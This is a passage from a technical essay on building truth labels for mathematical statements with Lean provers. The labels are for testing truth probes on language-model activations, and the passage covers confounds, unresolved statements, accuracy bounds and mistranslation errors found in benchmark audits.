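Topics also need to be balanced. After Bürger and colleagues removed $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They concluded that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth, and trained on equal numbers of statements from each topic. On topics left out of training, their classifier was 93.9% accurate and logistic regression 94.6%. In mathematics, each area should contribute as many true statements as false ones. This does not happen automatically, and BrokenMath, for example,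 has relatively few algebra problems because many algebra problems are inequalities whose altered versions are easy to disprove. Reserving a whole area, such as geometry, for the final test would show whether the chosen probe depends on features of the other areas.

Familiarity is harder to control. A well-known theorem may appear thousands of times in a model's training text and its false version never. A common measure is perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it is

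$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big)$$

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests how well probes separate true statements from false ones as the statements become less like the training text, as measured by perplexity. It concludes that "truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance".

Matching true and false statements by perplexity would remove the difference in familiarity, but it could also discard some of the clearest cases, because a model may assign a statement lower perplexity when it represents the statement as true. It seems better to generate new problems with arbitrary numbers. Probably no one has ever written down the positive solution of $n^2 + n = 73{,}813{,}872$, which is 8,591, so the model's training data is unlikely to pair the equation with either the correct answer or a wrong one. The model may not be able to evaluate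 such claims, however, so the numbers should be small enough for it to handle.

### Shortcuts that nobody has listed

A probe can pass all of these controls and still detect something other than truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on Llama 3.3 70B with examples in which truth conflicts with another feature. A probe trained on affirmed and negated statements about cities and Spanish words reached an AUC of 0.982 when false answers were more likely than true ones, so it was not just detecting likelihood. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it. For example, the model was asked to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the true answer was "(13)" while the false one was "[11]". The same probe had an AUC of only 0.070 on this test, which suggests it was tracking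 compliance with the instruction.

If researchers ask a model to write false theorems and read its activations in the same conversation, the false statements would be the ones that follow the instruction, so the probe could learn to detect instruction-following instead of falsehood. It is safer to collect the statements first, then present them all to the model in the same way in new conversations.

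To fix this, Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on examples that break the correlation. They added questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, and labelled both possible answers by whether they were correct. The probe scored 1.000 on all three of their tests, which they did not find surprising because they had designed the training data for this purpose. Better evidence is that it reached an AUC of 0.976 when both true and false answers followed a prompt to play someone like a flat-earther, compared with 0.885 for the best comparable probe trained on city and Spanish statements.

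On Gemma 4 31B, another probe was almost perfect on the three tests but had an AUC of only 0.171 with the role-play prompts, so the tests must have missed at least one more feature. The same could happen in mathematics. One precaution is to select a probe using negated theorems and wrong answers, then test it on altered theorems, since a shortcut that works for two of these sources may fail on the third.

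## What can be done with statements that are neither proved nor disproved?

Whatever the source of the statements, a prover will fail to settle some of them. Labeling these "false", on the assumption that a strong prover would have found a proof if one existed, can make most of the labels wrong. In the invented example of uneven labels, the prover left 400 true "every" claims and 100 false ones unresolved, so the label "false" would be wrong for 80% of them.

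### Why a failed search does not show that a statement is false

A proof in Lean is a finite text, so a program could in principle check every possible proof in order of length. If the statement has a proof, the program will eventually find it, though this may take longer than the age of the universe. Otherwise, it will run forever. Logicians call provability semi-decidable because a program can always confirm that a statement is provable when it is, but cannot always confirm that it is unprovable when it isn't.

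The program cannot simply stop at some maximum length and report that no proof exists, because no program can calculate, for every statement, a length that its shortest proof cannot exceed. If one could, checking every text up to that length would show whether the statement is provable, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide provability for all statements.

Searching for a proof and a disproof at the same time won't settle every statement, because some statements have neither. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, such statements exist in any consistent system that covers basic arithmetic and has mechanically checkable proofs.

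A program can always settle some restricted kinds of statement. For example, it can determine whether 8,633 is prime by trying every smaller divisor. For most other statements, provers stop when they run out of time or money, and a failure may only reflect the prover's limits. For instance, *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized all seven target theorems from two research papers, while Aristotle, a commercial prover, had failed on both papers after tens of hours. AlphaProof's training schedule allowed for such failures by retrying undecided statements at a lower rate instead of treating them as false.

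### Why a label may be missing

Some statements have no label because they are independent of the axioms: the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which states that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, cannot disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent.

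Lean doesn't use ZFC, but its three standard axioms don't settle the continuum hypothesis either. In 2019 Carneiro showed that Lean's logic can be interpreted in ZFC with additional axioms about very large sets. If that extended theory is consistent, it leaves the hypothesis open, so Lean does too. A user could add an axiom that decides the question, but the label would then only reflect the choice of axiom. But "ZFC neither proves nor disproves the continuum hypothesis" can get an ordinary label, since Jesse Han and Floris van Doorn have proved it in Lean.

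An independent statement may still be true or false. Set theorists disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis has a truth value, but few people doubt that Goldbach's conjecture has one. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes, and Lean could disprove the conjecture by checking all the primes smaller than that number. So if the conjecture is independent, it must be true. This doesn't give us a label, because we would first have to prove that the conjecture is independent. The argument fails for the twin prime conjecture, since no finite calculation could refute it.

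Independence probably rarely explains a missing label in number theory or competition mathematics, where most known independent statements are artificial. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) mentions it only as a theoretical caveat. More often, a proof or disproof probably exists but the prover hasn't found it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of problems stated in Lean, gives some evidence for this. The collection's maintainers froze a set of 100 open problems, and their first, inexpensive runs with three systems solved none. They have since reclassified 17 as solved. Thirteen of these now have formal proofs, one follows from another new result, and three had already been settled in the literature.

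Other claims can't be given to the prover because Mathlib lacks the definitions needed to state them. *Formal Conjectures* includes 251 files of additional definitions and lemmas to fill such gaps, but more than half of its statements are in number theory and combinatorics. It is easy to tell when a label is missing for this reason, but when a prover reaches its spending limit on a formal statement, the result doesn't show whether the statement is independent or just too hard.

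### How many statements stay unresolved?

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, shows how large the unresolved share can be for research problems (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). The system starts from a formal statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro breaks the proof into smaller claims, and AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each one. Gemini revises its draft using Lean's error messages. A cheaper model ranks the unfinished drafts, and the system continues mainly from the best ones.

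For a yes-or-no question, the formal statement contains a blank that AlphaProof Nexus can fill with "True" or "False", so it can settle the question either way. Erdős problem 125, for example, is about sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether these sums have positive lower density, meaning that they make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N once N is large enough. AlphaProof Nexus filled in "False" and proved that they don't.

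The team ran the system on all 353 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators that volunteers had written in Lean by February 2026. Each search stopped after 3,000 editing sessions if it had not found a proof. The system solved nine problems for a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on the other 344. It also settled 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

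Three months later, Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose language models with a few basic tools. Each model could submit a proof or a disproof. The table also includes a test from *Formal Conjectures* on 100 statements that are not open problems, of which half are research results and half are simpler.

| Statements | Prover | Settled |
|---|---|---|
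| 353 Erdős problems | AlphaProof Nexus, up to 3,000 episodes each | 9 (2.5%) |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 (9%) |
| The same 492 | Claude Opus 4.8, up to $50 each | 147 (30%) |
| A random 100 of the 492 | Claude Fable 5, up to $200 each | 44 (44%) |
| 100 statements that are not open problems | Claude Opus 5 with Lean tools | 68 (68%) |

The OEIS figures probably overstate what a prover would achieve on typical open problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues used a language model to select the conjectures, partly for how suitable they looked for automated proof, and it left out famous ones. Some of the successes may also be on formal statements that misrepresent the original conjecture.

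Theorems that mathematicians have proved are a more practical source of labels, but many of them have no checked proof either. Of the 2,923 solved research problems in *Formal Conjectures*, 42% have a known formal proof.

### Labels are scarcest where they matter most

Statements that get labels tend to have shorter proofs and to come from areas that Mathlib covers well, so they are not a random sample. People are also more likely to be right about such statements, so truth and "what a human would say" usually agree on them. The statements on which these two features disagree may therefore be mostly unlabeled.

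Suppose that a prover settles 600 of 1,000 statements, and that truth and human opinion differ on 2% of the settled statements and 20% of the unresolved ones. That gives 12 labelled disagreements and 80 unlabelled ones. If accuracy on the disagreement set is 90%, choosing between two candidates with a 1% risk of failure takes 15 labelled disagreements by the earlier formula, so 12 are too few.

Provers can now settle some questions that people had not. AlphaProof Nexus answered two that Erdős and András Sárközy had posed in 1970. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes another problem that an AI system solved, with no earlier solution found in the literature. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about polynomial maps, and said that Claude Fable 5 had helped find it. *Formal Conjectures* already contained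 a formal statement of the conjecture, and a Lean proof based on that statement confirmed the counterexample.

These cases show that labels can go beyond what people already know, but people aren't necessarily wrong about open questions. Mathematicians often believe a conjecture long before anyone proves it, and the proof then only confirms their opinion. People may have no opinion on an obscure conjecture. For almost half of the OEIS conjectures, the entry for the underlying sequence lists no links or references. A disproof of something that most mathematicians believed would be much more useful for separating the two features.

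The language model being probed may also be poor at judging hard statements. If the disagreement set consists of statements that took a powerful system hours to settle, the model's "truth" feature might be right about only 55% of them. Choosing between two candidates would then take 922 labelled disagreements instead of 15.

The better reply to the selection problem is that the statements that are hard for provers differ from those that are hard for people. For example, the claim that 8,633 is prime may mislead people, but Lean can refute it almost instantly because 8,633 equals 89 × 97. However, good performance on such claims shows only that a probe works on statements that are easy to prove or refute formally.

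### What the labelled statements say about the rest

How much could the unresolved statements change a probe's measured accuracy? Let $c$ be the coverage, $a$ the accuracy on labelled statements and $u$ the unknown accuracy on the others. If every statement is true or false, the overall accuracy is

$$A = ca + (1-c)u$$

Since $u$ must lie between 0 and 1,

$$ca \le A \le ca + 1 - c$$

With 60% coverage and 95% accuracy on the labelled statements, the overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.97. This range has width $1-c$, where $c$ is the coverage, so more labels from the same easy part of the collection won't narrow it unless they raise the coverage. With the 30% coverage that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved on the OEIS conjectures, the range at the same accuracy would be 0.285 to 0.985.

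If some unresolved statements have no truth value, we should leave them out, but we may not know which they are. Using the share of all statements as $c$ is still safe, because it makes the range wider than necessary. The calculation also assumes that the labels are correct and ignores sampling error.

We can narrow the range by making assumptions about $u$. If the probe does no better on unresolved statements than on labelled ones, but at least as well as guessing, then $u$ lies between 0.5 and 0.95 and the overall accuracy between 0.77 and 0.95. The upper limit is plausible if unresolved statements are harder for the probe as well as for people. The lower limit is less safe because the model may share people's mistakes, in which case the probe could do worse than guessing.

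To choose between two probes, we don't need to know the accuracy of either one on the unresolved statements. We can count how often they disagree there, which takes no labels. Call this share $q$. Where the probes agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies on the unresolved statements can differ by at most $q$. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies on the labelled statements, the first probe is certain to be more accurate on the whole collection when

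$$c(a_1 - a_2) > (1-c)q$$

Suppose the first probe scores 95% and the second 90%, again with 60% coverage. The left side is 0.03, so the first probe is better overall if the two disagree on fewer than 7.5% of the unresolved statements. If they disagree on 20%, as truth and human opinion did in the example above, the first probe needs a lead of more than 13 percentage points on the labelled statements. A smaller lead could still be good evidence that the first probe is better, but the second might be more accurate overall.

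### Leaving out, weighting or waiting

The simplest option is to leave unresolved statements out of the selection. This adds no wrong labels, and the result is valid for the kind of statement the prover can settle. Anyone who does this should report the accuracy together with the coverage and the rate of disagreement on the unresolved statements. Otherwise, readers could easily mistake 95% accuracy on the labelled statements for 95% accuracy on mathematics as a whole.

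Weighting is meant to correct for the missing difficult statements. Suppose a collection has 500 easy statements, of which the prover proves or disproves 450, and 500 hard ones, of which it proves or disproves 150. A probe classifies 98% of the labelled easy statements and 86% of the labelled hard ones correctly. Its plain average is 95%, because most of the labelled statements are easy. Giving the easy and hard groups equal weight, to match their shares of the collection, lowers the estimate to 92%.

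Reweighting the labelled statements works if the hard ones among them resemble the unlabelled hard ones, which we can't check directly. The weights also become extreme when coverage is low. Each of the nine solved Erdős problems would have to represent 39 problems, and one wrong answer would change the estimate by 11 percentage points. Reweighting can't help with a group that has no labels, such as independent statements.

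The cost of settling statements gives a rough indication of how well a probe will do on unresolved ones. If a probe is 98% accurate on statements that cost less than a dollar to settle but only 75% accurate on those that cost $50, we should expect it to be even less accurate on the unresolved ones. However, Adamczewski (2026), in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, advises scepticism about any conjecture settled for less than $5, because it may have been formalised incorrectly.

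Waiting for stronger provers has worked well recently. The number of settled OEIS conjectures rose from 44 in May 2026 to 160 in August, counting all of Adamczewski's experiments. In October, *h1* (2026) reported proofs of eight targets from *Formal Conjectures*, two of them after corrections to the formal statements. Spending more helps too, but the returns diminish quickly. In Adamczewski's tests, spending ten times as much raised the share of conjectures settled by roughly ten percentage points. If this trend continued from 44% at $200 per conjecture, settling about 64% would cost $20,000 per conjecture.

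Unresolved statements can also be used to test whether a probe's accuracy falls as difficulty rises. A researcher would choose a probe now, record its outputs on all the unresolved statements, and score them as the statements are proved or disproved. These statements would tend to be harder than the ones already labelled, so the two sets' scores could be compared. The language model must stay the same throughout, since a later version might have been trained on the new proofs.

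Unresolved statements can still be used in combination to test a probe. Polignac's conjecture is that for every even number k, infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by k. This implies the twin prime conjecture, which is the case k = 2. Both conjectures are open, but a probe that labels Polignac's conjecture true and the twin prime conjecture false must be wrong about at least one of them. More surprising implications would make better tests, because the labels from a probe for human opinion will probably be consistent with the obvious ones. A prover can check such an implication even if it can't prove or disprove either conjecture.

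### A third class for the probe

Another option is to give the probe a third answer besides "true" and "false". In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) built a probe that can answer "neither" when the model's knowledge supports neither a statement nor its negation strongly enough. Researchers rarely know what a model has read, so the two authors wrote such statements using invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

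Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe consists of three linear classifiers, which detect "true", "false" and "neither" separately. A further step converts the three scores into probabilities. Unlike most truth probes, it examines every token and learns which ones are informative. They tested it on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words.

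Ordinary two-way probes that could abstain when their scores were unclear still often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence. The three-way probe separated the classes much better and generalized better to the other subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth is not the same as a high score for falsehood.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested how wrongly labelling such statements affects a probe. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with invented statements labelled true. This changed about 5% of the probe's answers on cities, 12% on medicines and 41% on word meanings. When they instead relabelled statements about well-known fictional things, such as the city of Bikini Bottom,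 fewer than 10% of the answers changed in each subject.

The 41% may be partly due to the amount of relabelling, since the word dataset had 3,500 invented statements and 2,469 true ones. But it also had 2,448 fictional statements, and relabelling those had a much smaller effect, so the number of relabelled statements can't be the only reason for the difference. The experiment supports leaving unresolved statements unlabelled instead of assigning them all to one class.

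"Unresolved" would not necessarily make a good third class for mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture uses familiar words and appears in countless texts, so a probe that recognizes invented names may be uninformative about it. A model might also correctly represent an unresolved statement as true. Whether a statement is unresolved depends on the prover and the date. More than a hundred OEIS conjectures would have moved out of this class between May and August 2026, although neither their truth nor the activations of an existing model had changed. A probe trained to predict the class might just learn to detect difficulty or the word "conjecture".

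It makes more sense for the probe to abstain when the model's activations give no clear signal, whatever the prover found. We can test this on labelled statements by measuring how often the probe answers and how often its answers are right. A probe that answers 70% of the statements with 97% accuracy may be more useful than one that answers all of them with 85% accuracy. But a probe can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest statements, so we should compare probes that abstain equally often.

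## How does translation into formal language put wrong labels on informal claims?

A statement that gets a label can still get the wrong one, because the formal statement may not mean the same as the informal claim. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (On the real line, the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints is a compact set.) A faithful formal statement is

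```lean
theorem evt_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The last line means that the function's value at some point `x` of `K` is at least as large as its value at every point `y` of `K`.

A second version leaves out `hne`, the hypothesis that `K` has at least one element. The empty set is compact, and every function is continuous on it, but it contains no point where a maximum could occur. The second version is therefore false. A third version keeps all the hypotheses and swaps the quantifiers in the conclusion:

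```lean
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Now `x` may depend on `y`, so choosing `x = y` proves the statement for any function at all.

Lean accepts all three translations as well-formed. A good prover would prove the first, disprove the second and prove the third, so the same true theorem would be labeled "true", "false" and "true". The third label is right only by luck, because the same swap would turn the false claim "every continuous function on the real line attains its maximum" into a statement that is just as easy to prove, and the claim would be wrongly labeled "true".

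The second version is the more literal translation, since the English sentence omits the condition that the set is nonempty. Mathematicians take that condition for granted, so a translator who doesn't add it gets the claim wrong.

### Common translation errors

Many conditions go unsaid in the same way. A checklist for Lean translations in *CriticLean* (2025) mentions nonzero divisors, nonnegative numbers under square roots and nondegenerate geometric figures. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a missing hypothesis in CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems. One problem is to show that the midpoints between 997 points in the plane include at least 1,991 different points. An early Lean version did not require the 997 points to be different. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so a prover could have disproved this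 version of a true claim.

Translators also put variables in the wrong domain. Mathematicians often number a sequence from 1, but Lean's usual type for $n$ positions starts at 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give this textbook inequality as an example:

$$\Big(\sum_{j=1}^n a_j b_j\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_{j=1}^n j\,a_j^2\Big)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^n \frac{b_j^2}{j}\Big)$$

The Lean version starts $j$ at 0, so the first weight is 0 instead of 1. With a single term and $a = b = 1$, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so the formal statement is false.

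Mohammad and Sheikh give another example, the claim that every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. (The kernel is the set of elements that a map sends to the identity.) The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses, and this change makes the claim false. For example, the map that sends a pair of natural numbers $(a, b)$ to $a + b$ has a trivial kernel, because it sends only $(0, 0)$ to 0, but it sends both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to 1. A disproof would therefore reveal the change, although Mohammad and Sheikh class it as a difference of convention that tests of provability cannot detect.

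Some errors make the hypotheses contradict each other, so the statement is vacuous and a prover can prove it whatever its conclusion. Another CombiBench problem is about an infinite periodic word with minimal period $N$. Its first Lean version expressed "minimal" by requiring that no number below $N$ is a period. But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word and no word meets the requirement.

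FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 problems, contains a less obvious case. The informal hypothesis is that for every positive integer $n$, the terms $a_d$ sum to $2^n$ when $d$ runs through the divisors of $n$. The Lean version also includes $n = 0$. Lean's library gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the hypothesis requires an empty sum, which is 0, to equal $2^0 = 1$.

Lean's conventions can also lead to wrong labels. Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type. By convention, subtraction on the natural numbers returns 0 whenever the answer would be negative, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero also returns 0. These conventions change the meaning of familiar formulas without making Lean inconsistent. For example, "No real number $x$ satisfies $1/x = 0$" is true in ordinary mathematics, but a prover can disprove its literal translation by setting $x = 0$.

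Ammanamanchi and colleagues found such cases in published collections. One problem defines $P = t^2 - 12t + 180$ for whole numbers $t$ from 1 to 6 and correctly claims that $P = 160$ exactly when $t = 2$. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtraction gives 0 instead of a negative result. At $t = 2$, $4 - 24$ becomes 0 and $P$ becomes 180, so the formal statement is false. In another problem, $M$ is the set of numbers $a^2 + 1$ and $N$ is the set of numbers $b^2 - 4b + 5$, for positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$. The original claim that $M$ is a proper subset of $N$ is true, but with Lean's subtraction $N$ contains only 5, 10, 17 and so on, so it is a proper subset of $M$ instead.

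Typos can also go undetected. Lean can automatically declare unknown names as variables, so a misspelled variable may become a new one with no connection to the rest of the statement. If this feature is turned off, Lean reports an error instead.

### Which labels survive a bad translation?

Some unfaithful translations still produce correct labels. A formal statement is stronger than the claim if it implies the claim, and weaker if the claim implies it.

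| Formal statement | After a proof | After a disproof |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the claim | The claim is true. | The claim may be true or false. |
| Weaker than the claim | The claim may be true or false. | The claim is false. |

The extreme value theorem without the nonemptiness hypothesis `hne` is stronger than the original because it also covers the empty set. Its disproof shows only that the theorem fails for the empty set. The version with swapped quantifiers is weaker, and its proof does not show that a maximum exists.

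A mistranslated statement can still give the right label. One linear algebra exercise claims that, for a linear map $T$ on a finite-dimensional space, some subspace $U$ shares only the zero vector with the null space of $T$, and $T$ maps $U$ onto the whole range of $T$. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". This hypothesis is unnecessary, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it essential. Any complement of the null space can serve as $U$, and the axiom of choice, which Lean's library assumes, guarantees a complement in every vector space. The formal statement is therefore stronger than the exercise but still true, so a proof of it would label the exercise correctly.

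Leaving out part of the conclusion makes a formal statement weaker than the informal claim. A 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and then asks when equality holds. An early formal version contains only the inequality. If the informal claim includes both the inequality and the cases of equality, a proof of the formal version leaves the part about equality open, whereas a disproof would refute the whole claim.

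Leaving out a condition makes a "for all" claim stronger, and often false, but makes a "there is" claim weaker. For example, one exercise claims that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow $p$-subgroup for some prime $p$ that divides 312. The Lean version doesn't require $p$ to be prime or to divide 312, so $p = 1$ and the subgroup with one element satisfy it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that missing hypotheses and dropped goals both leave a statement weaker and easier to prove, which is right for dropped goals but not for hypotheses missing from a universal theorem.

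These rules are hard to apply in practice. Proving that a formal statement implies the claim requires a faithful formal version of the claim, and anyone who had one could use it to label the claim directly. Many bad translations are also neither stronger nor weaker than the claim. The rules are probably most useful for checking a suspected error by hand. If an expert notices that the formal version of a universal theorem is missing a hypothesis, a proof of it still shows that the claim is true, but a disproof doesn't show that the claim is false.

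### Why "false" labels suffer more

A small translation error rate can make many "false" labels wrong while hardly affecting the "true" labels. Suppose we collect 1,000 informal claims, mostly from textbooks, and 900 of them are true. Translation changes the truth value of 5% of the claims. The prover then proves 80% of the true formal statements and disproves 60% of the false ones.

| | True formal statements | False formal statements |
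|---|---|---|
| From the 900 true claims | 855 | 45 |
| From the 100 false claims | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 860 | 140 |
| Labelled by the prover | 688 | 84 |
| Wrong labels | 4 | 27 |

The prover labels 80% of the 860 true formal statements "true", but 4 of these 688 statements are translations of false informal claims. It labels 60% of the 140 false formal statements "false", but 27 of these 84 are translations of true informal claims. So 32% of the "false" labels are wrong, compared with 0.6% of the "true" ones. The overall error rate of 4% (31 of 772) hides this difference because most of the labels are "true".

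The cause is that true claims are so much more common. Five percent of a large group is 45 statements, and these end up among only 95 that are rightly false. If $t$ is the share of true claims and $e$ the share of translations that change the truth value, then the share of wrong "false" labels is

$$\frac{te}{te + (1-t)(1-e)}$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $e = 0.05$, this is $0.045/0.14$, or 32%. The prover's success rate does not appear in the formula, so a better prover would produce more "false" labels with the same share of errors. If half the claims were true, 5% of each kind of label would be wrong.

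The earlier remedy for uneven labels, keeping equal numbers of true and false statements, does not help if it is applied after translation. Here it would mean keeping all 84 "false" labels and choosing 84 of the "true" ones at random. The 27 errors would remain, and the overall label error rate would rise from 4% to about 16%. The informal claims have to be balanced before anyone translates them, for instance by including wrong answers to problems.

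The formula assumes that the prover disproves mistranslated statements as often as correctly translated false ones. The prover may well disprove mistranslated statements more often, because the empty set, the number 0 or 997 identical points make easy counterexamples. If it disproved 90% of the 45 mistranslated statements and 40% of the other 95, about half of the "false" labels would be wrong.

Missing hypotheses probably make mislabeling worse, because a translator that accidentally drops a necessary hypothesis produces the kind of false statement that Li and colleagues trained their models to refute.

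In a pilot study by Mohammad and Sheikh, 19% of the formal statements that a translation program produced for graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the original. This 19% can't simply replace the 5% in the formula, because a change in meaning often leaves the truth value the same. For example, the third version of the extreme value theorem would count as a change in meaning, but its label is correct.

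### An audit of five benchmarks

Benchmarks, the sets of formal problems that researchers use to test provers, show what kinds of error survive publication. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five for Lean: miniF2F (488 competition problems), ProofNet (371 undergraduate exercises), ProverBench (325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials), CombiBench and FormalMath. They wrote programs that look for risky patterns. When a statement contains a division, for example, one program tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor is not zero, and flags the division if it fails.

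The programs made 4,833 findings. Most were warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero and 796 about subtraction on natural numbers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues class 398 as certified, meaning Lean could confirm the problem. Half of these were axioms in ProverBench, and another 79 were counterexamples to formal statements.

These totals do not give an error rate. The audit covered 10,318 problems across 13 versions of the five benchmarks, counting each version separately. Seven were versions of miniF2F, and two of those contained the same formal statements. One problem could also cause several findings. The programs could not detect a well-formed statement that expressed the wrong claim.

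The full FormalMath collection is easier to interpret because it counts each problem once. The programs checked only simple cases, such as whole numbers from −10 to 10 and short lists, and found counterexamples to 55 of its 5,560 problems, or about 1%. If the original claims are true, a prover would wrongly label all 55 "false", and a stronger search would presumably find more.

Sometimes the informal source is wrong. A ProverBench problem gives the solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ as $x + u\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n$ with $u = y - 2x$, but the correct formula swaps $x$ and $u$. This error doesn't make the label wrong if the language model is given the same incorrect text and the translation is faithful, because the false text is then labelled false.

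Ammanamanchi and colleagues also tested language models as reviewers. In the first test, the models judged whether each of 55 ProverBench warnings was a real problem. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right in 83.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 81.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 81.5%. These scores are only slightly better than the 76% a model would get by accepting every warning, since 42 of the 55 were real. DeepSeek-V3 accepted nearly all of them and scored 68.5%. Some of the published counts conflict, since they list 17 false alarms accepted by DeepSeek-V3 when there were only 13.

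The second test was about meaning and used 92 problems whose correct verdicts were known from user reports and corrected versions. For each problem, a model compared the informal text with the Lean statement and answered yes or no for each of six kinds of error, for a total of 552 answers.

| Model with extended reasoning | Errors it found | Share of its warnings that were right | Correct answers |
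|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 30% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 85% | 30% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 24% | 54.6% |

The models missed few errors but raised many false alarms. The published rates imply that the correct answer was "yes" for roughly 85 of the 552 questions. A reviewer that always answered "no" would be useless, yet it would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than any of the models. The models were best at detecting that a translation used the wrong mathematical concept and worst at detecting errors of logical structure, such as hypotheses that contradict each other. All three gave fewer correct answers without extended reasoning. They date from late 2025, and newer models may do better.

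Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how errors affect provers' scores by correcting by hand the statements of 20 problems with certified errors. Two provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, had solved none of the original versions, which were unprovable. They solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Corrections can also lower scores. ProofNet contained statements that were weaker than the exercises, and the provers solved fewer problems in a corrected version. If a benchmark contains both kinds of error, their effects on the score may partly cancel, but both would still harm a collection of labels, because unprovable statements can lead to wrong "false" labels and weakened statements to unsupported "true" labels.

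### The miniF2F review

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the informal and formal statements of every problem in the miniF2F benchmark by hand. They found that more than half of the pairs did not match, and corrected over 300 Lean statements.

Most of these mismatches would not produce a wrong label. Typically, the informal problem asks for a number and the Lean version already contains the answer, which makes the statement easier to prove but not false. Ospanov and colleagues classed 88 Lean statements as simplified and 81 as excessively simplified, meaning that the goal had changed substantially. Restoring the original difficulty lowered the scores of all five provers they tested. The score of the best prover, Goedel-V2, fell from 82.0% to 74.2% on the test half of the benchmark.

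Sixteen statements were unprovable because of errors such as missing brackets or the wrong library function. One of them clearly gives a true informal claim the label "false". The claim is that if $r^{1/3} + 1/r^{1/3} = 3$ for a real number $r$, then $r^3 + 1/r^3 = 5778$. This is true with ordinary cube roots, and $r$ must be positive, because a negative $r$ would make the sum in the hypothesis negative. The Lean version uses a general power function that is defined for negative numbers by way of complex numbers, so $(-8)^{1/3}$ is 1 in Lean, not −2. Some negative values of $r$ then satisfy the hypothesis but not the conclusion, and Ospanov and colleagues proved one such counterexample in Lean. The kernel correctly accepted their proof, but the proof refutes the Lean version, not the informal claim.

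The problems in miniF2F come from competitions and textbooks, so nearly all the claims should be true. If a collection contained only true claims, every "false" label in it would be wrong, even if translation errors were rare.

The review also tested two translation programs, Herald and Kimina, allowing each up to 128 attempts per problem. On the test half of the original benchmark, an automated judge based on language models approved 97.5% of Herald's translations and 98.4% of Kimina's, while human experts in Lean approved only 62.7% and 90.6%. With one attempt per problem, the judge approved only 58.6% of Kimina's translations, compared with 88.1% for the experts. The judge's approval rate was therefore a poor guide to translation quality in both settings.

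Ospanov and colleagues then combined translation and proof, much as a labelling system would. With Kimina as the translator and Goedel-V2 as the prover, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems, but only 49.2% counted as solved once proofs of excessively simplified problems were excluded. More than a third of the accepted proofs were therefore for statements far easier than the original problems. When the translator instead received corrected informal statements that included the answers, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%, so only about 6% of the accepted proofs were excluded. Much of the trouble had come from the informal texts, not the translator. Since the competition claims are true, most of the "true" labels from such proofs would still be correct, but the proofs would not be evidence for them. If the same translator worked on a mixture of true and false claims, it could oversimplify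 a false claim and cause it to be labelled "true".

### Erdős Problem 124

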